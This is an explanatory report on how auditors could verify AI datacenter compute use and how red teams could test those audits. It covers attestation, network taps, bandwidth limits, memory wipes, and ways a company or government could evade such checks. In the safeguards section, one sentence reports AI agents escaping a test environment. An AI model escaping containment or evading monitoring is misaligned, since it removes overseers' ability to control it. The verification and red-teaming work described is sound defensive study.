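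Training is harder to repeat than inference, and Cankaya tested only inference. Some common routines for the backward pass add numbers in an unpredictable order, though frontier developers often prefer predictable alternatives. Repeating a whole training run would also be far too expensive. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how to check fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, in pieces. The company saves and hashes the numbers that pass between blocks of the model's layers, and the checker recomputes only the blocks it selects.

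#### Current work

Amodo's pilot on a rack of H200s combines network taps with DiFR, a method of checking a model's answers that tolerates small numerical differences. The pilot's results should help show whether this approach works on real equipment, where cables can fail and clocks can be out of sync. Amodo is also working on packet hashing and tap design.

Daniel Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a form of re-execution in which the auditors never see the company's code. The company would commit in advance to a fixed model and fixed inference software. The rules would limit the data going into and out of each job and the computation it could use. A million tokens of text is about 2 megabytes, so an ordinary answer would fit easily within the data limits. Training on a trillion tokens would need a million times as much input.

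A company that split training into many small jobs to get around the limits would have to give each job the current state of the training run, which can take up 10–20 terabytes for a large model, millions of times more than the limit would allow. This proposal could suit a company that refuses to let even a regulator's computer read its code.

Zero-knowledge proofs would make the checking cluster unnecessary, because they let a company prove mathematically that a certain model produced a certain answer without revealing the model's weights. The main obstacle is how long the proofs take to compute. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The chip could do the pass itself in under a second. If the time grew in proportion to the length of the text, proving 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens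 would take about 87 chip-days. A large company could spare the chips for that, but frontier models are much bigger. Reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside the proof also adds time. In one experiment on tiny models, it took about ten times as long as a proof that used simpler whole-number arithmetic. These proofs are less necessary for audits of companies, because a regulator can own the checking cluster.

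### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation needs no extra equipment because it uses keys already inside the chips. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains the chain of signatures behind it. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software before running it and adds the hash to a record that later software can't rewrite. The chip signs this record with a second key, which is itself signed with the built-in key. The manufacturer's certificate authenticates the built-in key. An auditor follows the signatures back to a certificate obtained from the manufacturer.

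Current Nvidia chips offer two forms of this technology. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes platform attestation, which shows that a chip is genuine and has the right security updates. Confidential computing adds a protected area, the kind of secure enclave that OpenMined used in its demonstration. On servers with H100s, this area also depends on security features in Intel's or AMD's processors, according to Lenovo Press's setup guide. Auditors would therefore have to trust both Nvidia and the processor's maker.

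Attestation is probably most useful to an auditor as proof that a chip runs Nvidia's own firmware, since a company could otherwise use altered firmware to falsify the chip's readings. It reveals much less about the chip's workload. It identifies software by its hash, which is meaningless unless someone has examined the code that produces that hash. It doesn't show how hard the chip worked, or whether approved software sent its data to another machine. It also covers only the chips that respond, so auditors should treat a chip that gives no signed statement as unaccounted for.

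The chain fails if the manufacturer is dishonest or if someone extracts a chip's keys. Researchers have repeatedly broken protected areas of this kind on several makers' processors, sometimes using physical access to the machine, which a datacenter's operator always has. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can't inspect the hardware well enough to know whether it works as promised.

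Both risks are smaller in an audit of a company that buys its chips. As discussed with chip backdoors, Nvidia has little reason to help a customer deceive auditors, and embedded auditors can use seals and cameras to make it difficult to open thousands of servers unnoticed. But when a company designs its own chips, the chips' signed statements are only as trustworthy as the company. Aarne proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access logs to cover an entire datacenter, but says this will need common standards because the existing tools are a patchwork.

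Confidential computing is not ready for general use in large AI services. *Beyond Training* (2026) found only partial support among vendors. Google's and Amazon's main AI services don't offer it for inference through their APIs, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any confidential inference. According to the same review, companies could comply with a requirement within two to three years by adapting existing technology. Confidential computing also slows data transfers on H100s. Cankaya expects that low-overhead encrypted communication across large clusters will require Nvidia's Rubin generation or later.

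Confidential computing can interfere with other checks. If a protected area hides its encryption keys from the company, the company can't give them to auditors, who then can't read the traffic that a network tap recorded. For now, platform attestation on every chip and ordinary encryption on the network would give auditors more information than confidential computing would.

### Bandwidth limits and memory wipes

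If a company declares that a cluster is only for inference, auditors can make training there impractical instead of trying to detect it. Training needs far more communication between racks than inference does, so the company could disconnect the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the remaining connections.

Suppose the limit was 10 megabytes a second per rack. By Cankaya's figures, 72 H100-class chips generate around 108,000 tokens a second. Sending them takes less than half a megabyte a second if equipment outside the rack adds the formatting. A full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to leave the rack, whereas ordinary training sends an update every few seconds.

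The limit needs only simple network equipment. The larger drawback is that the company couldn't switch the cluster to training when demand fell, and it might have to rewrite software that spreads one model over several racks. Services that handle video would also need a much higher limit.

Better training methods are the main threat to this approach. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained with updates that were compressed 146-fold and sent only once every 30 steps. If the same settings worked for a trillion-parameter model, each update would take about 46 minutes to send. Thirty steps might take five minutes to compute, so the limit would slow training roughly tenfold but not stop it. Nobody knows how well such methods would work across thousands of racks.

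Limits on incoming data would also hamper reinforcement learning, because the racks that generate answers need new weights regularly, and a full set would take 28 hours to arrive. But smaller patches to the weights could arrive much faster, so a determined company might get around this obstacle too.

#### Clearing what a rack has accumulated

A memory wipe removes anything a rack has built up, such as a partly trained model. Auditors couldn't tell whether the company had erased its machines on request, so they make each machine fill its memory with numbers the auditors can predict. They then ask for the numbers at random locations and allow too little time for the machine to recalculate them. If it answers correctly, it must have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

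Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports a first test of this method, in which the firm measured how fast an H200 server could produce the numbers. With an assumed time limit of one millisecond, a cheating processor could do about 40,900 calculations before its answer was due, so the test used numbers that take at least 65,536 calculations to recreate. By extrapolation, wiping one tray of a newer GB200 rack would take about 43 minutes, not counting disks.

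Disks are far slower to wipe. Amodo's test drive was rated at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, which took an hour and 35 minutes. At that speed, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would need over 24 hours. All the trays in a rack must be wiped at the same time, or the company could move data from one tray to another.

Disks also contain spare space that a server can't normally reach. According to one outside reading of Amodo's estimates, a full wipe would leave more than 100 terabytes of this space untouched across a rack, enough to hold many large models. Amodo expects to leave less than one gigabyte of ordinary memory unwiped once it has a minimal operating system for the purpose.

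The obvious answer is to keep disks out of inference racks and load approved weights from a separate store, and Amodo plans to study designs of this kind. A 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of a rack's time if done daily, or 0.4% if done weekly, plus the time to reload the weights. Wipes and bandwidth limits also work better together. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack could send out at most 864 gigabytes between daily wipes, less than one full update of the trillion-parameter model. Network switches have memory too, though, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

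### What to install first

If the opponent is only a company, auditors can begin with commercial equipment and leave out most protections designed for rival states. The table gives a possible order for a site with 20,000 chips, which would be worth about $940 million at Cankaya's price of $12 million per 256-chip unit.

| When | What to install | Approximate cost | What auditors gain |
|---|---|---|---|
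| First month | Taps on the lines leaving the building | Under $100,000 | A record of outside traffic that the company can't edit |
| First month | Platform attestation on every chip that supports it | Staff time | Evidence that the firmware is genuine |
| First year | Taps on the storage network | $3–5 million | Evidence of which weights and data each job loaded or saved |
| First year | A checking cluster with eight H100s | $240,000 for the chips | Exact repeats of sampled inference jobs |
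| Later | Sampling taps between groups of chips | $2–14 million | Direct evidence of large undeclared training runs |
| Later | Bandwidth limits and memory wipes on inference racks | About 3% of those racks' time for daily wipes | Protection that doesn't depend on recognizing training |

The order and timing are judgments, since nobody has installed this combination at a working datacenter. In the first month, the regulator should also order the company to keep the data behind each hash and to start logging batch sizes and software versions, because auditors can't repeat a job later without these settings.

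Cankaya ranks taps on the outside lines above taps on the storage network, mainly because the outside taps are cheap. The storage taps may be more valuable for catching a hidden training run. A company could train a model without sending much data out of the building, but its regular saves of the weights would cross the storage network without matching any declared job. The company could instead save to disks inside the servers, which is another reason to keep disks out of as many servers as possible.

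The later devices are expensive or could disrupt the company's work, so the regulator should first test them on a few racks, with a red team trying to defeat them. It could also reserve them for companies whose records repeatedly fail to match the cheaper measurements. If a company designs its own chips, the storage taps should be installed in the first month if possible, because auditors would learn very little from attestation.

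## Testing the regime with a red team

Most published tests of sensors and classifiers measure one device on one machine. They don't show whether a team of auditors, working with incomplete logs and many false alarms, would catch a company that was hiding a training run. Baker and colleagues warn that many verification technologies still need to be built or stress-tested, and they list pilot programs and red teaming among the things the field still needs.

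A red team is a group with permission to act as a cheater. If it plants a known number of harmless violations at a site, the regulator can count how many the auditors find.

### Setting up a test

The regulator first needs a claim precise enough to test. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* gives the example of a claim that a cluster ran only inference during the reporting period. A datacenter with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The regulator might define a violation as training that uses more than 1% of them, equivalent to 200 chips running all month. It also has to list the machines that the claim covers and decide whether generating answers for reinforcement learning counts as training. Otherwise the two sides could argue afterward about whether the red team had broken the rule.

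The next decision is what resources to give the red team. Covert testers at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counterfeit documents with equipment and materials that anyone can buy. GAO (2007) explained that a criminal with moderate means and no inside knowledge could therefore exploit any weakness they find.

An AI company has much more than that. A red team to match it might have ten people, including a former cluster administrator and a former auditor, with six months to prepare and the use of 1,000 chips. At $300,000 a year each, the staff would cost $1.5 million for the six months. The team should have administrators' passwords and the auditors' written procedures, because a company that worked alongside auditors for a year would learn those procedures anyway. It shouldn't know which jobs the auditors will sample. It shouldn't have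 help from the chip's designer unless the company under audit designs its own chips.

Even a weak red team can expose a weakness if it gets past the auditors. In 2015, auditors "without any special knowledge or training" tested security screening at eight US airports, and the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015), the Department of Homeland Security's watchdog, called the results "disappointing and troubling." But if the regime's auditors catch a weak red team every time, they may still miss a strong one.

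The safest violation to plant is a job that would have been legal if the company had declared it. For example, the company could omit from its declarations an ordinary training job that it wanted to run anyway. The test would cost little because the company keeps the model, whereas a useless job on 1,000 chips for a week would cost $336,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The red team could also move a few chips to another room, or load a different model from the one declared.

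GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes a similar system for X-ray screening at airports. Software adds pictures of fictional guns and explosives to X-rays of real bags, and screeners have to spot them. Officials may replace pictures that screeners nearly always identify, and they review those that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically hard. A regulator could maintain a library of planted violations in the same way. It should also check that the tests are happening, since nearly 14% of airports reported no results from the X-ray system in 2013.

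Only a small control group should know the plan. Its members could be an official from the regulator, a senior manager at the company and an engineer responsible for safety. Before each test, the group gives the regulator a sealed description of the planned violation, so that a company caught in a real violation can't claim it was a drill. The auditors know that tests happen but not when, and in some months the red team plants nothing. The auditors treat every finding as real until the control group tells them otherwise.

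For each violation, the control group records whether the auditors found it, how long detection took, what evidence they used and how many hours of work they spent. Delay matters because finding a 60-day training run on day 70 is much less useful than finding it on day 10. The control group also counts the honest jobs that the auditors wrongly reported, including in months without a planted violation. The auditors then fix the weaknesses, and the red team returns with new violations, because repeating the old ones exactly would mostly test the auditors' memory.

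Red-team tests can't measure how well whistleblowing works. Staff who run a planted job know it is authorized, so they have no guilty conscience and no reason to fear punishment. Real conspirators might be more or less likely to talk than they are. If an employee outside the control group notices the job and reports it, that should count as a detection, and the company must not punish the employee.

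### How warnings spoil covert tests

Several bodies have long run covert tests at US airports. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, counted eight covert audits of screening by that office since 2004. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for the screening, also ran roughly 6,500 tests a year under one of its own programs. The government classifies the detection rates, but a source cited by Kerley and Cook (2017) in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* said that screeners, their equipment or their procedures had failed more than half the time.

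The DHS Office of Inspector General (2006) confirmed that between August 2003 and May 2004, officials from TSA and its contractor at San Francisco's airport followed the inspector general's testers on foot and by surveillance camera, and warned screeners in advance of some of the tests.

Another leak, in 2006, reached many more people. The inspector general planned to test 14 airports and was on the third when a TSA office emailed a warning to 388 staff. The email described the testers' methods and what one tester looked like. According to DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), a senior official recalled the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people received it. Four of them worked at airports still due to be tested.

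Nobody at TSA told the inspector general, who therefore could not change the testers or their methods. TSA denied that the email had compromised the tests and pointed out that airport police had spread the warning first. The sender said he had thought the testers might be impostors. Even if that was true, the results from the remaining airports were no longer comparable with those from the first three.

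Tests can also lose their secrecy without a deliberate leak. TSA had teams from headquarters and teams from local airports run the same tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared their results, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. At passenger checkpoints, the local teams consistently recorded higher detection rates than the headquarters teams, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for reliable results. GAO had already reported in 2016 that an independent contractor's tests suggested TSA's figures were too high.

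GAO's staff saw some likely reasons when they watched the local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint, where screeners could recognize him. At another, a screener said colleagues could often tell when a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. More tests can't correct this kind of bias, because it affects every test.

TSA's inspection office ran its tests more carefully. It told an airport's security director about a test only immediately beforehand, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after one round because news of a test spreads quickly. Its statisticians chose airports at random and decided in advance which kinds of results they would exclude, so that nobody could later discard a result because it was embarrassing.

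Most of these habits would suit a datacenter. The company's regular technicians should carry out any physical changes, since auditors would notice a stranger even if they missed the change itself. Planted jobs shouldn't share a username, a starting time or any other feature that auditors could learn to recognize. The rules should require anyone who hears of a leak to report it to the control group the same day.

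### Who should run the test

The airport results suggest that people shouldn't evaluate their own team. In a chip audit, the red team tests the auditors, so they are in the same position as the local airport staff. The table compares them with three other candidates for the red team, and the roles it lists are suggestions based on judgment.

| Who runs the test | Advantage | Main problem | Suggested role |
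|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee | Knows its own systems | Learns which violations the auditors miss | Provide machines and technicians |
| The auditor | Can test often and cheaply | Has a reason to set easy tests | Practice between official tests |
| A government laboratory | Has legal powers and no contract to lose | May lack skilled staff, and officials may bury bad results | Choose the tests and grade them |
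| A rival company | Has the skills and a motive to find every gap | Could learn secrets, exaggerate failures or use the gaps itself | Attack the equipment at a neutral site |

Rivals have tested verification equipment together before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo cites as an inspiration, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site.

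By law, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must run mock attacks on each nuclear plant at least every three years and limit conflicts of interest that could influence the results. Inspectors and military advisers design the attacks, and a mock enemy force tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors judged the defense effective in 30 of 33 exercises in 2025, marginal in one and ineffective in two. The NRC reported that the defense was effective in 33 of 35 exercises in 2023. US plants are now moving toward testing themselves.

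These results are much better than the airports', but the tests are different. The plant must know the date of a mock attack in advance because it has to provide a second guard force for the exercise while its normal guards continue to protect the site. A mock attack therefore shows what well-prepared guards can do, not how alert they are on an ordinary night. Embedded auditors need both announced exercises, which can show whether they are able to find a hidden job, and covert ones, which can show whether they would notice it during a normal week.

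The NRC reduced the exercises it leads at each plant from three to two in 2014. The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposes letting plants write the detailed attack scenarios themselves, subject to the agency's approval, and having inspectors stop labeling exercises effective or ineffective. After 2028, the agency plans only to observe a single exercise that each plant runs.

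The staff argue that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that artificial features of simulated attacks can distort the outcome. They also acknowledge that plants' scenarios could vary in quality and that people may see the oversight as less direct. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* compares the planned exercises to professional wrestling and says they create an unacceptable potential for conflicts of interest. Nobody has results from the new system yet, but the airport comparison supports the critics.

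The best red team for AI audits is probably a government laboratory or a publicly funded institute that controls the test plan and hires engineers with experience at several AI companies. The law could also copy the NRC's duty to limit conflicts of interest.

### From a table-top exercise to a working datacenter

Nuclear inspectors begin with drills on a model of the plant to help them choose what attacks to test live. A regulator could start the same way, by putting the red team and the auditors in one room. The red team would describe how it would hide a training run in the 20,000-chip datacenter, the auditors would say which records they would check, and a referee would decide what they would find. In a few days, they might discover that nobody has access to the repair log or that two supposedly separate records come from the same database. The exercise can't produce a detection rate,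 because the referee is guessing what the records would show.

Designers can also invite criticism before they build anything. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on a verification system for rival states, makes firm claims on purpose so that readers will correct them.

The next stage uses a single rack, where the red team can open servers, cut cables and load altered firmware without interrupting a customer. Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers researchers free use of a site in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish what they find. The site has one cabinet and is suitable for testing meters, network equipment and inspection routines. Lucid can't guarantee any AI chips there, and says the site is the wrong place to measure the patterns of large training jobs.

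Detection is harder in a working datacenter because of problems such as broken chips, badly labeled jobs and hurried technicians. The red team should start with one planted violation that the auditors know about, to check that it does no damage, and then begin the covert tests. It should use only methods that it has already tried safely on the rack.

### Lucid's testbed

Lucid's European project falls between the last two stages. The company is installing monitoring equipment on two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute whose clusters run real work for domestic users. The institute has agreed to let the equipment sit in the path of that work.

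The tests cover three kinds of claim: where the chips are, how they are used and which model they have loaded. Lucid combines several devices to check them:

- A small programmable board starts before the server does, checks the firmware of the server's parts and signs the power readings.
- The processors and AI chips attest to the software and model they have loaded.
- A programmable network card and a traffic limiter restrict and measure the data going in and out, without keeping its contents.
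- A separate computer in the cluster compares all these signals with a signed list of declared jobs. It then issues a receipt linked to the previous one, which makes it harder to alter an old receipt unnoticed.

Lucid builds and repairs the system. The host institute decides how to attack it and doesn't show Lucid the test plan beforehand. This avoids the main problem with the airports' local tests, which were chosen by people who wanted the system to succeed. The red team's targets include attestation, power readings, hidden network traffic and physical tampering. The two sides agree on rules for publication before testing begins, and they will publish the results even if the system fails.

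Lucid Computing has also published its targets. The system should estimate computation from power use to within 10%, and detect network traffic above an approved limit and unauthorized movement of the chips. Lucid must also repair every vulnerability the red team finds and rates high or critical.

Some of these targets are too loose for a regulator. A 10% error in the earlier example of 100,000 chips would leave about 3 × 10^25 operations in doubt, three times the EU's threshold. The targets for location and traffic include no minimum detection rate or limit on false alarms, so a single detection could satisfy them. Lucid also hasn't set a public deadline for releasing the results.

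The announcement describes an 18-month project and reports no results. If the project began in the second half of 2026, it should finish in the first half of 2028. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the system can't detect undeclared chips. At 40% utilization, the 16 chips would need about 50 years to perform 10^25 operations, so the red team can only plant scaled-down violations. The project tests equipment and software but not auditors who can interview a technician or walk into a machine room.

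Even so, it fills a gap. Lucid cites a status report by Amodo that rates adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. According to that report, red teaming of systems that re-run recorded work hasn't started, and physical security and the installation of network taps are behind schedule.

### What the AViD workshop reported

The Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD) workshop produced similar findings in May 2026. Two AI safety groups, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, organized the event alongside a major computer security conference, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended. The organizers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), concludes that many of the approaches are not yet ready for use at scale, although participants thought stronger systems were becoming technically feasible. It reports no red-team results or detection rates.

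Much of the discussion was about proving which version of a model is running. The summary describes this as achievable with current methods and commercially useful, because customers and developers also want to know that nobody has tampered with a model. It lists evidence about training, such as how much computation a run used, under future research. A regulator could therefore start by testing the claim that a cluster is running a particular model. Once those tests work, it could test the claim that the cluster did no training.

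The workshop also discussed how well different tools withstand attack. Power sensors give a rougher picture than confidential computing but may be harder to manipulate from inside the machine. A red team should therefore attack the tools together to see whether one still works when another fails.

### How many trials are enough?

The formula for sampling chip records also works for planted violations, with the miss rate in place of the share of false records. After *n* trials without a miss, the highest miss rate that remains possible, at 95% confidence, is:

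1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 trials, this is 9.5%. A perfect score in 30 trials is therefore compatible with auditors who miss almost one violation in ten.

The table shows how many trials a regulator needs to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below a chosen level.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials if the auditors miss none | Trials if they miss one | Trials if they miss two |
|---|---|---|---|
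| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The regulator has to decide before testing starts how many trials to run and how many misses to allow. If it kept adding trials until the results looked good, the 95% figure would no longer be accurate.

A longer test is also less likely to fail good auditors. Auditors who miss only 2% of violations have a 56% chance of passing a 29-trial test that allows no misses, and about an 88% chance of passing a 61-trial test that allows two. Both tests rule out a 10% miss rate.

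Realistic trials take time. If the red team staged one two-week violation a month at a single site, 61 trials would take about five years and 299 would take about 25. Five sites could complete 61 trials in about a year, but the result would be an average across the sites, so one site with poor auditors could go unnoticed. A 1% limit is practical mainly for automatic checks, where the red team could, for example, insert hundreds of false records into the log from which auditors choose jobs to re-run.

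NRC staff sensibly prefer two mock attacks per inspection to one, because a single attack may end quickly or test only one route into the plant. But even two successful defenses would be compatible with a failure rate of 78%, so the agency can't learn much about a particular plant from its exercises, though it can learn about the industry as a whole.

#### Why untried strategies remain unknown

The calculation assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the violations a company might attempt. Thirty copies of the same violation don't meet that condition, because auditors who know how to find one will probably find them all.

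When the red team tests a mixture of violations, a low average miss rate can hide a high miss rate for one strategy. If the red team tries ten strategies three times each and the auditors catch every attempt, the average miss rate is probably below 10%. But catching all three attempts at a single strategy is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% for that strategy. The regulator should therefore pay more attention to the worst result than to the average.

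A red team only tests the strategies it tries, however many trials it runs. Auditors might catch 299 out of 299 training jobs disguised as inference and still have no way of finding a cluster in another building. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a similar weakness against unfamiliar disguises.

The regulator can reduce this risk by changing the red team every year and paying for strategies that earlier teams didn't consider. Baker and colleagues suggest a contest run by NIST as one form of red teaming, which would bring in more people with different ideas. But a contest can't prove that every strategy has been found, so a report on the tests should list the strategies tested rather than give a single detection rate for "cheating".

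### Criteria for passing and failing

A regulator could use the criteria below for a first full year of covert tests at five sites. The numbers are starting points, which the regulator should revise after a pilot.

| Measure | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Misses | At most two in 61 planted violations |
| Variety | At least ten strategies, including two that the auditors' procedures don't mention |
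| Worst strategy | No strategy missed twice |
| Delay | Nine in ten detections within 14 days of the job's start |
| False alarms | At most one formal accusation against a company that did nothing wrong |
| Cost | Within the auditors' normal budget, without extra staff for the test |
| Repair | A named person responsible within 30 days, and a successful retest within six months |

The NRC's grades could be useful for individual trials. Its inspectors call an exercise marginal if the guards prevented the worst outcome but the attackers first "destroyed" some of their target equipment. Similarly, a trial would be marginal if the auditors discovered the training run late but before it finished. It would be ineffective if they found the run only afterward or not at all, and the regulator should count that as a miss. If someone leaked the plan or the planted job crashed, the trial would be indeterminate,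 and the red team should replace it.

The NRC staff's objection to win-or-lose grades has some merit, because auditors who could lose their jobs over a failed test would have a reason to seek advance warning. But without a passing threshold, nobody could say whether the audits were reliable enough to depend on. A failed test should therefore limit what the auditors can certify. If they failed the test for inference-only clusters, they would have to pass a retest before certifying any more clusters as inference-only, and no individual would be punished for an honest mistake.

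Repair deadlines matter because agencies often leave known problems unfixed. GAO found that TSA's inspection office had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new repair process since 2015, and that TSA had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. In some cases, managers took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

Secrecy can cause even longer delays. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that in September 2025 the Department of Homeland Security let only 13 people see an important red-team finding about airport screening. Those 13 did not include the leaders of TSA, the agency that had to fix the problem. The inspector general issued the final report in November and was still waiting for a formal response in March 2026.

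The regulator should publish the number of red-team trials, misses and false alarms within a set time, perhaps 60 days. It could withhold technical details until the auditors have fixed any weakness the trials exposed, but not indefinitely. The people responsible for the repair should receive the full findings immediately.

### Safeguards and legal cover

Each test needs a written plan that lists the machines, dates and permitted actions. The red team should stay away from customer data, keep model weights inside the building and leave cooling and fire systems alone. Someone in the control group must be reachable at all hours and able to stop the test. If the red team uses AI agents, it should run them on a closed network, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July. After the test, the team restores every setting, returns every chip, corrects the false records and keeps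 a sealed copy of the false versions.

A planted violation can also show the company a way to cheat that works. If a job runs for two weeks and nobody asks about it, the company's manager in the control group will know. After any miss, the auditors should assume that the company knows about the weakness, and should use other means to watch for cheating that exploits it until they have fixed it. The regulator can also limit what the company learns by testing the most dangerous strategies only at a neutral site.

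In the United States, unauthorized access to a computer can be a crime, and so can knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency. The red team therefore needs written permission from everyone who controls part of the site, including the landlord and any cloud provider. The company's permission isn't enough when a test involves a false declaration to the regulator. The law that creates the audits should expressly allow such declarations if the sealed plan describes them, and should protect the staff who follow that plan. Violations outside the plan would still be treated as ordinary violations, even if a red team member committed them.

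## When a government stands behind the company

The red team in these tests has the resources of a well-funded company but none of a government's powers. Much of the case for auditing existing chips depends on no government using those powers to help a company cheat.

Government help also undermines the auditors' authority. A company lets them in because a regulator can punish it for refusing. If the government wants the cheating to succeed, it can dismiss the auditors, suppress their reports or never appoint any. State-track auditors therefore have to answer to a different government. In the most important case, American auditors would work in China and Chinese auditors in the United States.

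### What a government can add

A government can force suppliers to help the company cheat, for example by making a chip designer sign firmware that reports false data or add a hidden circuit that auditors would struggle to detect.

This power covers only suppliers within the government's reach. Beijing can't compel Nvidia, so American auditors could place some trust in Nvidia chips at a Chinese site, but very little in Huawei chips. Chinese auditors would have a harder job at an American site, because most of the chips there would come from designers subject to US law. The Americans are more exposed when it comes to simpler parts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that US datacenters rely on key components made in China, many of which can be compromised. Auditors' own meters and recorders could also contain such parts.

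A government can also silence staff. In the earlier example of 30 people sharing a secret, fear cut the chance of exposure within a year from 45% to 6%. Employees might have nobody safe to tell either, because giving information to foreign auditors could count as espionage.

Official records are much less useful as evidence, because a government could falsify customs data, electricity contracts and company registers so that they all agree. It couldn't alter a foreign seller's invoices or another country's satellite images.

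A government can put chips on a military base that auditors aren't allowed to enter, and it has experts who can tamper with hardware. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

### Which parts of the audit survive

The table goes through the auditors' tasks. The ratings are inferences from what a government controls, and nobody has tested them.

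| Task | What a government could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing auditors | Choose, pressure or dismiss them | Fails unless another government appoints them |
| Entering declared sites | Delay entry or declare rooms secret | Weakens |
| Counting chips at those sites | Little, if auditors can touch and test the chips | Still works |
| Checking sales records | Falsify records of chips made at home | Works for imported chips, weak for others |
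| Finding hidden sites | Falsify power and customs data, or use military land | Weakens badly |
| Comparing logs | Coordinate false entries across teams and companies | Fails without outside measurements |
| Interviewing staff | Threaten or coach them | Mostly fails |
| Attestation | Extract keys or compel the designer | Fails as the only evidence |
| Network taps and re-execution | Attack the devices or route traffic around them | Works only with stronger equipment |
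| Red-team tests | Keep its best methods secret | Weakens |

Government backing weakens physical counting less than other checks, because counting relies least on what people tell the auditor. An auditor can walk to a rack, choose a chip and time its calculations, which would expose a missing chip even if official documents listed it as present.

Red-team tests are less reliable when a government backs the company. An intelligence agency could simulate the cheating, but it would be reluctant to show a rival its best techniques, so the auditors would be tested against a weaker threat than the real one.

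Hidden sites become a bigger problem because a government could use many small ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small datacenters. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret datacenters, because the supply chain is narrow and there could be hundreds of sites to find.

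### The case for relying on inspectors

Choussat and Khoja designed whole-lab inspection for the United States and China. They think even a state would struggle to hide a large project from people who sit beside the staff and read their work logs.

Part of their argument is that each government would gain from seeing inside the other's labs, because a reckless AI project could destabilize the world whichever country ran it. They also argue that inspection would sacrifice little secrecy, since states can already steal the labs' secrets.

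They also rely on there being few chipmakers. If both governments obtained the leading producers' full production and sales records, they could estimate how many chips exist and subtract the declared ones. Satellite images and electricity data would be a further check.

A refusal to admit inspectors would be informative too. If China closed a large AI site to them, the United States could respond with export controls or, in harsher versions of the argument, sabotage, without knowing what the chips there were computing. States already treat a refusal of nuclear inspections as grounds for pressure.

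The last argument is historical. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads for more than two decades. Harack and colleagues add that better ways of verifying missiles expanded the political options late in the Cold War and eventually made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

The historical argument supports less than Choussat and Khoja claim. Arms inspectors had narrow access. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 short inspections a year, whereas whole-lab inspection would put people permanently inside the other side's most valuable companies. The agreements were also fragile. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the Russian-American inspection regime under START and New START lasted decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to its suspension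 in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

### Why inspectors may not be enough

Security services would probably refuse to open classified sites, even if their government had signed the agreement. An intelligence agency that runs AI models on intercepted messages can't let a rival's inspectors read its logs. Punishing a refusal works only if the other side knows that the site exists and contains AI chips. Both governments would probably want to keep some sites closed, so they might agree to exempt military sites, which would leave a place to hide a training run.

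Harack and colleagues offer two partial remedies. Governments could start keeping AI chips away from sensitive military equipment now, so that later inspections reveal less. Researchers could also study datacenters built into containers. Both sides would inspect and seal such a container and fit it with monitoring equipment, and the owner could then move it to an undisclosed location. The rival would know what kind of computing took place inside without knowing where the container was, though nobody has shown that this works.

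Inspectors could also be spies. States may be able to steal AI secrets anyway under present security, but both governments have reason to improve it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests keeping the weights of the most advanced models in purpose-built datacenters modeled on the sealed rooms where US defense organizations handle classified material. Admitting Chinese inspectors to such a building would expose much more than admitting them to a present-day lab.

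Inspectors could even learn things that help their own government cheat. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A* imagines officials from both countries working in each other's labs when someone discovers a very efficient way to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Both governments would then know the method, and each could use it in secret on a small number of chips.

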